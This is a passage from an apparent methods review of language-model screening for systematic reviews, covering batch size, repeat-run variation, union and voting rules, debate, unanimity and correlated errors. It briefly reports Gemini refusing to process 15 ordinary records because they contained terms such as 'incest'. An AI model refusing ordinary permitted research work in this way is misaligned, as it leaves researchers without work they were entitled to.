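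When the model screened records in groups of ten, each conversation still started with a file of about 100 records. The model judged ten, gave a reason for each, and went on when the review lead typed "next". This shortened each answer but not the conversation, which by the last group contained decisions and reasons for about 90 earlier records, so it was not a test of smaller batches. This configuration also ran only once and found nine fewer eligible records than the first batch run, a difference that could be due to chance.

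### Why batching may not be the cause

The case for batching is reasonably good. For both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, the batch run and the one-file run were on the same day and used the same criteria. GPT-5.4's batch and one-file results differed by 50 eligible records, far more than the difference of one between its two batch runs. But each model screened the single file only once, so nobody knows how much a second attempt would have differed.

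Going from twelve files to one also changed several things at once. The model had more text in its context and had to return more than 1,100 decisions instead of 100. It also worked in a single conversation, where an early misreading of a criterion can affect every later record, rather than in twelve, where it would affect only one file. The web interface may also handle long spreadsheets differently from short ones, in ways users cannot see.

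Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 may have missed more on the single file because it did less work on each record. It worked visibly for about 46 minutes on that file (2.5 seconds per record), compared with 66 and 52 minutes in the two batch runs (3.5 and 2.8 seconds per record). If so, a user might be able to correct the problem without splitting the file.

Figalová and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. They tested combinations of model and configuration that a review team might use, not every model with every batch size. A better test would fix the model version, shuffle the records and repeat each configuration several times. It could also give the model all 1,131 records but ask for decisions on only 100 of them. The likely cause would be the length of the input if recall stayed low, or the number of decisions if it recovered.

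### The same run on two days

On 18 March, the researchers repeated the GPT-5.4 batch run of the previous day with the same prompt, files and record order.

| | All records | Eligible records |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs kept | 454 | 247 |
| Only the first run kept | 39 | 14 |
| Only the repeat kept | 55 | 15 |
| Neither run kept | 583 | 40 |

The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records. Their recall differed by only 0.3 percentage points because the repeat missed 14 eligible records that the first run had included, but included 15 that the first had missed. Reviews based on the two runs would therefore have included partly different sets of studies. Decisions were no more stable for eligible records than for the rest, changing for 9% of them and 8% of the others.

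Some of this variation is built into language models, which usually pick each word fragment partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but even at zero the answers can vary because of rounding and the way servers divide up the computation. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 12 mostly older models five times each at temperature zero on 518 papers from two software-engineering reviews. They measured the agreement between each model's runs with a coefficient that equals 1 when all ratings are identical. It ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3. Yet the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash typically varied by only one or two percentage points between runs, so here too decisions on individual papers changed while the totals stayed nearly the same.

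The totals can also change when the same run is repeated. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 165 records twice, three weeks apart. The records came from a review of antibiotics in joint replacement, and human reviewers had kept 26 of them. GPT-5 first kept 62 records, including 25 of those 26. Three weeks later it kept 39, including 22 of the 26, so its recall fell from 96% to 85%. A team that ran it only once could not have known which result it had. GPT-4o was steadier in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, making the same decision on every run for each of 50 randomly chosen records.

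Repeating a run can at least help find doubtful cases. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends automating only the decisions on which all runs agree and sending the rest to a person. In the gaze review, that person would have checked 94 records, 29 of them eligible. The 40 eligible records that both runs dropped would still have been missed.

### What the union rule adds and what it costs

Under the union rule, a record stays in if either of two screeners keeps it. Adding a second screener can therefore raise recall and the number of full texts to read, but can't lower either. Figalová and colleagues calculated the results for pairs of screeners. The last column below compares each pair with its first-named screener working alone.

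| Pair | Records kept | Eligible records found | Recall | Extra records per extra eligible record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 batches and their repeat | 548 (48.5%) | 276 | 87.3% | 3.7 |
| Review lead and student team | 647 (57.2%) | 310 | 98.1% | 3.5 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 batches | 648 (57.3%) | 307 | 97.2% | 3.8 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 batches | 648 (57.3%) | 296 | 93.7% | 3.9 |
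| Review lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 762 (67.4%) | 310 | 98.1% | 5.9 |

In the first four pairs, each additional eligible record required about the same amount of reading, but the pairs differed in how many records a second screener could add. Repeating the GPT-5.4 run added only 15, because the second run made most of the same mistakes as the first. The two runs missed 40 of the same eligible records, compared with about 9 if their misses had been unrelated. The review lead missed 54 eligible records and the students missed 56, with only 6 in common. Under a union rule, people who often disagree are useful to each other because each finds records the other missed. The lead and the students made the same decision on 72.8% of all records, far less often than the two GPT-5.4 runs did.

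Paired with the review lead, GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the student team. It added three fewer eligible records and left practically the same number of full texts to read. The students spent 27 hours screening, plus about three hours on training and discussion, while a GPT-5.4 batch run took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. Adding the model looks worthwhile for a team that would otherwise have only one reader. But two GPT-5.4 runs with no human reader would have missed 34 more eligible records than the human pair did.

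Which models are combined matters more than how many are used. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 together found 295 eligible records, but they kept 820 of the 1,131, so people would still have had to read almost three quarters of the set in full.

### Eligible records that nobody counted

All these recall figures depend on which full texts the review lead read. The lead read only those that at least one of the four screeners had kept. Nobody assessed the remaining 209 records in full, and another 63 texts could not be obtained. An eligible study among the 209 would count neither as found nor as missed. Methodologists call this partial verification, and it usually makes recall look better than it is.

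If one in ten of the 209 records, or about 21, were eligible, the recall of the first GPT-5.4 batch run would fall from 82.6% to 77.4%. The combined recall of the two human screeners would fall from 98.1% to 92.0%, because by definition neither had kept any of these records.

The later run in groups of ten kept 13 of the 209, and a second look at their titles and abstracts showed that 11 were clearly ineligible. The other two should have gone on to full-text reading. The overlap between the human screeners gives a rough estimate of the total number of eligible records, by a method that biologists use to count animals. The review lead found 262 eligible records and the students 260, with 212 in common. If they had found them independently, the total would be about 262 × 260 / 212 = 321, only five more than the known 316. The true number is probably higher, since a vague abstract is likely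 to mislead both.

Partial verification also favours the screeners that helped to choose the full texts. An eligible record that only the first GPT-5.4 batch run kept would enter the reference standard, but one that only a one-file run kept would not. This cannot explain the whole gap for GPT-5.4. Even if all 27 unassessed records that its one-file run kept were eligible, that run would have found 238 eligible records, compared with 261 for the batch run. The comparison is less certain for Gemini 3. Its one-file run kept 123 unassessed records and its batch run kept 43, so eligible studies among them could close part of the 35-record gap.

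The review lead also had an advantage. The lead screened the records alone and later judged the full texts, so an unusual reading of the criteria would have affected both decisions in the same way. This may help explain why the lead had the highest F1 and accounted for six of the seven eligible records that only one screener found.

The comparison also leaves out the 4,160 records discarded by title. If one in 200 was eligible, the review lost about 21 studies before the comparison began. Reviewers could estimate the loss by reading a random sample of the discarded records in full, provided the sample is large enough to detect rare misses.

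### From one record to 790 at a time

A Swedish team tested batch size much more systematically, on an easier subject. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) used a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack, in which 93 of the 790 records were relevant. They gave four models 1, 10, 25, 50, 100, 150, 200, 400 or 790 records per prompt and ran every combination ten times, with the records always in the same random order. The models had to return a table with a decision and a one-sentence reason for each record.

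They report recall and specificity, and precision can be calculated from these because the numbers of relevant and irrelevant records are known. At 100 records per prompt, for example, GPT-5 had a recall of 97% and a specificity of 98%. It therefore kept about 90 of the 93 relevant records and 14 of the 697 irrelevant ones, so its precision was about 87%.

| Model | Recall at 100 | Precision at 100 (approx.) | Recall at other batch sizes | Size at which output failed |
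|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 73% | at least 99% up to 400, 98% at 790 | none |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 87% | 95% at 1, 97–99% from 10 to 200 | 400 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 77% | 88% at 200, 48% at 400 | 790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 64% | 85% at 1, 98% at 200 | 790 |

Because irrelevant records far outnumbered relevant ones, small changes in specificity noticeably changed precision. GPT-5's specificity was 98% or 99% at every batch size that worked, which corresponds to a precision of roughly 86% to 93%. GPT-5 mini's precision fell from about 77% at 100 records to about 44% at 400, but the 44% is very uncertain because specificity at that size varied widely between runs.

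Fagerberg and colleagues counted a prompt as failed if the model returned no usable table, for example because rows were missing, even after up to three retries. GPT-5 failed completely at 400 records. The table's length is unlikely to be the only reason, because 400 rows at about 30 tokens each take about 12,000 tokens and GPT-5 can return 128,000, although its hidden reasoning also counts towards that limit.

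This kind of failure wastes time but is easy to notice. GPT-5 mini's result at 400 is more dangerous because the model returned complete tables but missed half of the relevant records. Counting the rows would not have revealed the problem. A team could catch it by mixing into each batch a few studies it already knows are eligible and checking whether the model keeps them.

Some models did better with several records in a prompt than with one. GPT-5 did slightly better with ten or more, and the recall of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 85% with one record to 98% with 200. These results conflict with the idea behind Anchan and Sen's formula that every additional token in the context makes an error more likely. Perhaps the model compared the records with one another, so that a borderline trial looked more relevant beside a paper on cancer or gene therapy. The experiment was not designed to test this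 explanation.

There are reasons for some caution about the high scores. When all ten single-record runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted the human label, two reviewers rechecked the record, and they changed five records from "include" to "exclude". The changes may well have been right, but the reviewers looked for errors only where one of the tested models disagreed. A model that rejected all five would have had a recall of at most 95% under the original labels. With 93 relevant records, even perfect recall is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

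The models' training data may also have included the answers, since earlier versions of the Cochrane review had been public for years. Fagerberg and colleagues argue that this matters little for comparing batch sizes, because every test used the same models. But a model that can identify a trial from its title doesn't have to rely as much on the abstract, so large batches would do less harm than they would with unfamiliar studies.

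Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98% recall with 790 heart records, so a long input does not always ruin recall. GPT-5.4, a newer model, found only 66.8% of the relevant records among 1,131 about gaze. The two tests differed in subject, interface, number of records and share of easy cases. Of the 790 heart records, 651 were obvious exclusions, while such records had been removed before the gaze test.

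### Flat accuracy on simple tasks

Database researchers have found even less harm from batching. *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching* (Qu, Madden and Li, 2026), presented at a VLDB conference workshop, tested five models with 1 to 100 texts per prompt. Tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive or a tweet ironic. Accuracy stayed flat as the batches grew, and processing became up to 14 times faster.

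Qu and colleagues' only task with scientific abstracts was to find papers on a particular way of compressing language models, and two models' scores fluctuated on it. They attribute this to the measure, because only one of the 100 papers was relevant and recall could only be 0% or 100%. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that the task most like screening provides no useful evidence about how often models miss relevant papers. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning, which screening studies often leave on.

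In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) put up to 1,000 tweets in a single prompt. Six of eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy between single tweets and batches of 100. GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because many answers were unusable. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers padded the prompt with background text in a separate test, but it did fall when the model had to judge each tweet on 25 questions instead of four. The amount of work in a prompt may therefore matter more than its length, at least with texts as short as tweets.

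Output can also fail in small batches. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested models on political texts. With ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items in one task. In a separate batching test, GPT-5.5 gave unusable answers for 68% of the items in another task. At such rates, a screener that treats unusable answers as exclusions would lose most of the relevant records.

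### Changes that the totals conceal

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) come closest to testing the effect of batching itself on screening. They screened 6,642 records from five software-engineering reviews twice, once with one record per prompt and once in batches of 20. Batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama 3.3's decisions, depending on the review, and between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's. Each setup ran only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. That share is probably small for Llama 3.3, because adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant records to the batch prompts changed none of its decisions.

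In one review with 71 relevant records, batching raised Llama 3.3's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46. The model kept 101 records it had previously dropped, 29 of them relevant, but it also dropped 13 it had previously kept, all of them relevant. A team looking only at F2 would have seen a clear improvement and missed the loss of those 13 records, nearly a fifth of the relevant total.

Batching raised the share of records that Llama 3.3 kept by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where fewer than 20% of records were relevant. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share by 25 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model compares the records in a batch and tends to include a moderate share of them. If so, batching would harm recall least in ordinary reviews, where relevant records are rare, but the evidence is weak because only one review had a high share of relevant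 records.

They advise teams to screen a first sample one record at a time and compare the decisions before batching the rest. When a program sends the prompts, large batches also save little more time than small ones. Qu and colleagues found that eight texts per prompt already gave a median of 89% of the possible time savings. People working in a chat window have more reason to use large files, since screening one record per prompt would have taken 1,131 messages in the gaze review.

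## Several models judging the same record

When agents split a corpus, only one agent reads each record. The alternative is to give every record to several models and combine their answers, much as review teams have two people judge the same study. This multiplies the reading, but one model's answer can correct another's mistake. One method is the union rule, which keeps a record if any screener votes to include it. Others are to average the models' scores, have the models debate, have another model decide, or accept only unanimous decisions.

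*Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared averaging, debate and adjudication by another model across 28 reviews. Averaging saved the most reading and cost the least. But a combination of models can do worse than its best model, and voting cannot recover a relevant record that all the models reject.

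### Three ways to combine answers

The 28 reviews come from CLEF eHealth 2019, a public benchmark for screening software. Twenty assess treatments, with 39,792 records in total, and eight assess diagnostic tests, with 26,830. The share of relevant records ranges from 0.2% to 36.1% across the reviews. The three models were GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all small, cheap models from 2024.

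Akinseloyin and colleagues turned each review's criteria into questions. For every record, each model answered each question with "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and gave a reason. An older language model, BART, then used this text to estimate the probability that the answer was positive. A record's score was the sum of these probabilities over all questions. The records were ranked by score for people to read from the top, so the models didn't exclude any.

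The study calls its first method majority voting, but it averages scores:

combined score = (score from model 1 + score from model 2 + score from model 3) / 3

If three models score a record at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.5, a majority vote would reject it because two of the scores are below the cutoff. Averaging the scores would keep it, since the mean is 0.57, so one high score can outweigh two low ones.

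In the debate, each model saw the other two models' answers and reasons and could revise its own answer once, which produced three revised rankings. For adjudication, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read all three answers. As a "judge", it gave its own answer, which replaced the others. As a "ranker", it graded each model's answer from 0 to 1, and the grades became weights in the average.

### Measuring a reading order

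Recall and precision need a cut-off, which a ranking doesn't have. Average precision doesn't need one, because it is calculated by taking the precision of the list down to each relevant record and averaging the results. If the three relevant records in a list are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.60. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision over all reviews.

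Work saved over sampling (WSS) measures how much reading the ranking saves. At 95% recall, it assumes that people read down the list until they have found 95% of the relevant records:

WSS@95% = (records left unread / all records) − 0.05

The formula subtracts 0.05 because reading a random 95% of the records would also find, on average, 95% of the relevant ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are relevant and the 19th relevant one is in position 300. Stopping there leaves 700 records unread, so WSS@95% is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

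MAP depends mostly on the top of the list. If the last relevant record in the first example moved from position 10 to position 1,000, average precision would fall only from 0.60 to 0.50, although people would have to read a hundred times as far to find it. WSS is therefore more useful for systematic reviews. But it overstates the work saved, because people would have to stop exactly when they reach 95%, and in a new review nobody knows when they have reached it.

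| Method | MAP, treatments | MAP, tests | WSS@95%, treatments | WSS@95%, tests | Cost for all 28 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini alone | 0.395 | 0.271 | 0.464 | 0.428 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 0.389 | 0.266 | 0.481 | 0.529 | $13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.290 | 0.182 | 0.430 | 0.407 | $70 |
| Average of the three | 0.462 | 0.341 | 0.606 | 0.680 | $111 |
| Debate, GPT's revised answers | 0.376 | 0.271 | 0.449 | 0.534 | $163 |
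| Debate, Gemini's revised answers | 0.402 | 0.276 | 0.509 | 0.573 | $139 |
| Debate, Haiku's revised answers | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.540 | $224 |
| Average of all answers after debate | 0.456 | 0.328 | 0.589 | 0.579 | $304 |
| Adjudicator as judge | 0.427 | 0.284 | 0.517 | 0.550 | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator as ranker | 0.452 | 0.345 | 0.525 | 0.593 | $1,613 |

With averaging, people would find 95% of the relevant records after reading about 34% of the corpus in the treatment reviews and 27% in the diagnostic ones. With the best single model, they would have to read 47% and 42%. Adjudication cost more than 14 times as much as averaging and saved less reading.

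A combination of the two adjudication variants had a slightly higher MAP than averaging, with 0.463 and 0.352, although the abstract credits averaging with the highest MAP as well. The paper's $526 cost for averaging after debate counts the first round of answers three times, which the table above corrects.

Some of the differences are too small to matter. In the treatment reviews, averaging beat Haiku's debated ranking by only 0.007 on WSS@95%, while the results for individual reviews had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The lead was larger in the diagnostic reviews, but there were only eight of them.

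### Why averaging did so well

Averaging helps when models make different mistakes. Suppose that each model's score contains a random error with variance σ² and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of L scores then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / L]

Averaging the scores of three models removes a third of the error variance if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but only 13% if it is 0.8. Before the debate, the rank correlations between the three models' scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.56. Models also agree when they are right, so these figures don't measure the correlation between errors, but they are low enough that averaging could help.

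The debate made the models' answers more alike, so averaging the revised answers helped less. Gemini mostly kept its original answers. Haiku, the weakest model, changed its scores so much that they were closer to those of GPT and Gemini than to its own earlier ones. It improved a great deal, probably because it adopted the better models' answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate between equally good models should add little. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong answer a weight of 2, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then receives five answers from agents like itself and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected weights are 6 and 4, and the agent's average chance of being right is still 60%, although a particular debate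 can raise or lower it.

The argument assumes that agents count answers and find good reasons no more persuasive than bad ones. It also doesn't cover a weak model that learns from stronger ones, as Haiku did. Choi and colleagues found the pattern they predicted when they tested five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 was right 72.1% of the time alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a simple vote. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Longer discussion doesn't seem to help either, since Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found in *Voting or Consensus?* that more rounds before a vote reduced performance.

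The way Akinseloyin and colleagues calculated scores also put debate at a disadvantage. Before the debate, they gave BART both the answer and the reason, which produced finely graded scores. After the debate, they gave it only the answer, because a reason might also discuss the answer the model had abandoned. With only three possible answers per question, many records must have had the same score, and the models' stated confidence had to break the ties.

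A further test supports this explanation. The researchers combined each method's scores with a measure of how closely the record's text resembled the inclusion criteria, which separates tied records. In the diagnostic reviews, WSS@95% rose to 0.708 for averaging and to between 0.690 and 0.705 for debate, nearly closing the gap. In the treatment reviews, it was 0.696 for averaging and between 0.658 and 0.690 for debate. The reason to prefer averaging is therefore more its low cost than a proven advantage in quality.

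Text similarity without any questions or answers had a WSS@95% of 0.552 in the treatment reviews and 0.600 in the diagnostic ones. This was better than any of the three models alone, so tests of elaborate agent systems should include text similarity as a baseline.

The adjudicator's grades also added little. They averaged between 0.76 and 0.92 for the three models, so the weighted average was close to a plain one. The adjudicator most often rated Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from its own family, as the best. This could be bias towards that family or a correct judgement, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was the strongest of the three on several measures.

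### Debating only the disagreements

Debating only the records on which two models disagree takes less computation than debating every record. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this approach in *Automating Literature Screening with Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking*, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-35B on 2,107 records from five education reviews. Each model alone found 42% of the 172 studies included in the reviews. After up to three rounds of debate, the pair found 49%, about 12 more studies.

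This kind of debate can't have a higher recall than the union rule, because a record that both models reject is never debated, and the union rule keeps every other record. The union rule would therefore have had a recall of at least 49%, although people would have had more records to read. Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison, or how they scored the 92 records still in dispute.

The models can also work in sequence. In *Automated Literature Screening for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Treatment* (2025), one model screened the records of nine liver-cancer reviews, a second criticised its decisions, and a third settled conflicts. The system found 90% of the included studies with a precision of 15%, but the critic rarely disagreed with the first model. This may be because most of the records were easy, but the critic was also given the first model's decisions, so it wasn't an independent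 second reader. The study did not test the first model alone on these records, so it's unclear what the other two added.

### Accepting only unanimous decisions

Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept the models' decision on a record only when all three models agree, and send all other records to people. For exclusions, this works like a union rule with a human check, because a record is excluded automatically only if all three models reject it.

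In the researchers' own review, people first screened 471 of the 2,514 records and used them to refine the criteria and the prompt, which took 22 attempts. GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet then agreed on 402 of the 471 (85%) and wrongly rejected one of the 50 relevant records among those 402. Gemini refused to process 15 of the 2,514 records because they contained terms such as "incest", so people had to read those. Across the other 2,499, the three models agreed on 2,049 and wrongly rejected 2 of 237 relevant records, although the reference standard for most of these records was a single person's decision.

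Hilkenmeier and colleagues calculate that this reduced the number of human decisions from 5,028 to 1,458, or by 71%. They counted two readers for the first 471 records, but three people read them. With all three counted, the reduction is 62%.

They also applied the rule to four older datasets. The scores below cover only the records on which all three models agreed.

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Recall | Precision | F1 |
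|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown 2016 | 79% | 97% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Meijboom 2021 | 57% | 100% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Menon 2022 | 61% | 85% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Measles | 82% | 88% | 93% | 0.91 |
| Own review, first 471 records | 85% | 98% | 92% | 0.95 |
| Own review, 2,499 records | 82% | 99% | 84% | 0.91 |

The published scores imply that the models unanimously rejected 4 of the 27 relevant records in the Menon data and about 60 of the 530 in the measles data. Under the proposed workflow, no one would have checked these rejections.

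Hilkenmeier and colleagues advise teams to give up automatic screening if F1 on the first sample is below 0.9 or if a coefficient of agreement with the human decisions is below 0.8. This safeguard wouldn't have helped here. Only the Meijboom dataset fails the test, and the models missed nothing there. The Menon and measles datasets pass. F1 gives misses no extra weight, so a team that wants to guard against wrong exclusions should set a minimum recall instead.

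Full agreement scores higher than majority voting in the paper because the calculation leaves out the contested records, which tend to be harder. The comparison is misleading, since both methods make the same decision when all three models agree. The actual advantage of full agreement is that people read the contested records. On the first 471 records, a majority vote would have missed about five relevant ones, while full agreement missed one, plus any that people overlook among the 69 contested records.

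### ReviewPilot against a single prompt

ReviewPilot uses several agents, but only one judges each record, following instructions that another prepares. Xue and colleagues compared it with *AgentSLR*, which also makes one call per record, and with a single prompt containing the same criteria. The test used 5,614 records on Lassa fever, Nipah, SARS and Zika, of which experts at Imperial College London had included 854.

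The main result is a macro F1 of up to 0.776. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for included and excluded records. Since most records are irrelevant and easy to exclude, the score for excluded records is usually high and raises the average. In the liver-cancer study, for example, F1 was 0.22 for included records and about 0.98 for excluded ones, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.60.

In the following table, the last three columns are calculated from the published macro recall and the share of records kept.

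| Model | Method | Macro F1 | Records kept | F1, included records | Recall, included records | Relevant records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Single prompt | 0.696 | 35.4% | 0.55 | 91% | 77 |
| GPT-6 Luna | AgentSLR | 0.713 | 33.1% | 0.56 | 90% | 89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | ReviewPilot | 0.766 | 27.4% | 0.63 | 89% | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Single prompt | 0.632 | 44.6% | 0.48 | 95% | 42 |
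| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | AgentSLR | 0.717 | 33.4% | 0.57 | 91% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ReviewPilot | 0.776 | 26.0% | 0.64 | 87% | 109 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Single prompt | 0.567 | 53.5% | 0.43 | 97% | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | AgentSLR | 0.654 | 42.4% | 0.51 | 96% | 34 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ReviewPilot | 0.757 | 29.3% | 0.62 | 91% | 77 |

Compared with the single prompt, ReviewPilot raised macro F1 by 7 to 19 points, depending on the model, but it also missed more relevant records with every model. With DeepSeek, it missed 67 more but left about 1,040 fewer full texts to read. That trade is worthwhile if missing one study is no worse than reading about 14 unnecessary full texts. For the other two models, the break-even point is between 20 and 25. Madeyski and colleagues suggest counting one missed study as ten unnecessary full texts, which would make ReviewPilot the better screener with all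 three models. A team that must avoid missing studies might still prefer the single prompt, which is also cheaper.

ReviewPilot's gain over the single prompt varied by disease. With GPT-6 Luna, its macro F1 was 12 points higher for Zika but less than 2 points higher for Lassa and Nipah. On Nipah, AgentSLR scored slightly higher than ReviewPilot.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the agent structure. Xue and colleagues refined ReviewPilot's screening procedure using its scores on these records, so ReviewPilot may do less well on a new review. They also ran AgentSLR with less reasoning than its developers had used, and ran each system only once. Some of the improvement may have come from ReviewPilot's instructions making the model stricter, which a change to the single prompt could also do. A fairer test would compare the three systems' recall on new reviews, with each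 system keeping the same number of records.

### One small model that beat every vote

*Comparing Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Strategies in LLM-Based Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Akinseloyin and colleagues. It tested four open models small enough to run on a laptop on 200 records about electronic voting with blockchain technology. The best of 25 configurations was a single model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with ten labelled examples in its prompt.

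Ten of the 200 records were used as examples, which left 190 for the test. Qwen found all 69 relevant records and kept 29 irrelevant ones, so its recall was 100%, its precision 70.4% and its F1 0.826. The four best combinations also found every relevant record in this set but kept 43 or 44 irrelevant ones.

The difference came from the models voting alongside Qwen. With the same examples, Llama alone had a precision of 56.2% and Mistral 48.6%, so the two could outvote Qwen when it correctly rejected a record. The fourth model, Granite, kept almost every record. Weighting the votes by each model's stated confidence changed almost nothing, because Llama and Mistral reported high confidence on more than 96% of records.

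Qwen's lead over the combinations was statistically significant, but the test favoured it in some ways. The researchers chose the examples partly from records the models had often got wrong in an earlier test on the same 200. They also picked the winner from many configurations after seeing the results. The two human reviewers had disagreed on a quarter of the records, and Qwen's precision on these was only 45%, so some of its apparent errors may be cases where the label itself is debatable. Even so, the study is good evidence that adding weaker models can make a screener worse.

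However, Zabaleta and Lin found that a vote could beat their best single configuration if they set the required number of votes well. To reach perfect recall, they kept a record if it had at least three votes from five strong configurations or four from ten lenient ones. Lower thresholds kept nearly everything, and higher ones were too strict.

### Mistakes that models share

Suppose three models each miss 10% of the relevant records. If their misses are unrelated, a majority vote misses 2.8% and the union rule, which keeps any record that at least one model includes, misses 0.1%. Now suppose half of each model's misses are records that all three misread, perhaps because the abstract leaves out the treatment. The majority vote then misses 5.8% and the union rule 5.0%. Adding more models that misread the same records can't bring either figure below 5%.

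In the measles data, the models tended to miss the same relevant records. The published scores imply that a majority vote missed about 117 of some 730 relevant records and that all three models missed about 60. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have missed only about a dozen records for the same number of majority-vote misses.

Models also share false positives. In the electronic-voting study, the five best configurations wrongly kept 48 records between them, and all five kept 28 of these. Nineteen of the 28 were mostly surveys, tutorials or position papers without an original contribution. Their abstracts contained the right terms, but the models did not identify the type of paper.

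Models can still make the same errors when they can't see each other's answers. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a scoping review on student evaluations of teaching, used models from DeepSeek and Mistral that judged records separately, and sent their disagreements to people. The review acknowledges that both models may still be wrong in the same way. Models trained on similar text can learn the same wrong associations, and an ambiguous criterion in a shared prompt can cause them all to make the same error.

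Tests outside screening show how much this can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone did not show which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore gain less from a vote than the older ones that Akinseloyin and colleagues tested.

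Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. However, the diverse groups also gave fewer correct answers on that exam and left more questions undecided.

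Studies with multiple-choice questions often measure how frequently models pick the same wrong option. In the Colombian test, this happened 87% of the time. The measure is useless for screening because there are only two options, so two models that are both wrong about a record always give the same answer. Review teams can instead count the relevant records in their calibration sample that both models reject. With 50 relevant records, as in Hilkenmeier and colleagues' sample, that count will usually be too small to distinguish a good pair of models from a mediocre one.

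## A full issue of the Cochrane Library: precision when few records are relevant

In some of the test sets described so far, more than a quarter of the records were relevant. In an ordinary search, about one record in a hundred is relevant, and often fewer, which lowers precision. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 800 selected records, a third of them relevant, and then on 119,695 records, of which about one in 440 was relevant. The models were no worse at screening the large set, but the best precision was 9.6%, compared with 92.7% on the small one.

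### The same 271 records, screened twice

Sanghera and colleagues used all 23 reviews in the August 2023 issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews as test material. They reran the original searches, removed records published after the original search dates, and dropped 8,604 records without an abstract. The reviews had included 271 of the remaining records. The number of records per review ranged from 189 for tube feeding in motor neurone disease, where the review had included none of them, to 20,319 for stroke care.

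The small set contained all 271 relevant records and 23 randomly chosen irrelevant ones from each review. The researchers used it to try six prompts with each of six models. One prompt showed only the title. The other five also showed the abstract and encouraged inclusion to different degrees, from not at all to "extreme". For most models, the researchers kept the prompt with the highest balanced accuracy, but for GPT-3.5 they chose one with which the model had found every relevant record. They then screened the full set with five of the models, leaving out GPT-4 because its successor, GPT-4o, had done better.

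| Model | Recall, 800 | Recall, all | Specificity, 800 | Specificity, all | Precision, 800 | Precision, all | F1, 800 | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 45.8% | 0.4% | 0.628 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4 | 60.5% | – | 97.5% | – | 92.7% | – | 0.732 | – |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 94.9% | 81.8% | 3.8% | 0.862 | 0.074 |
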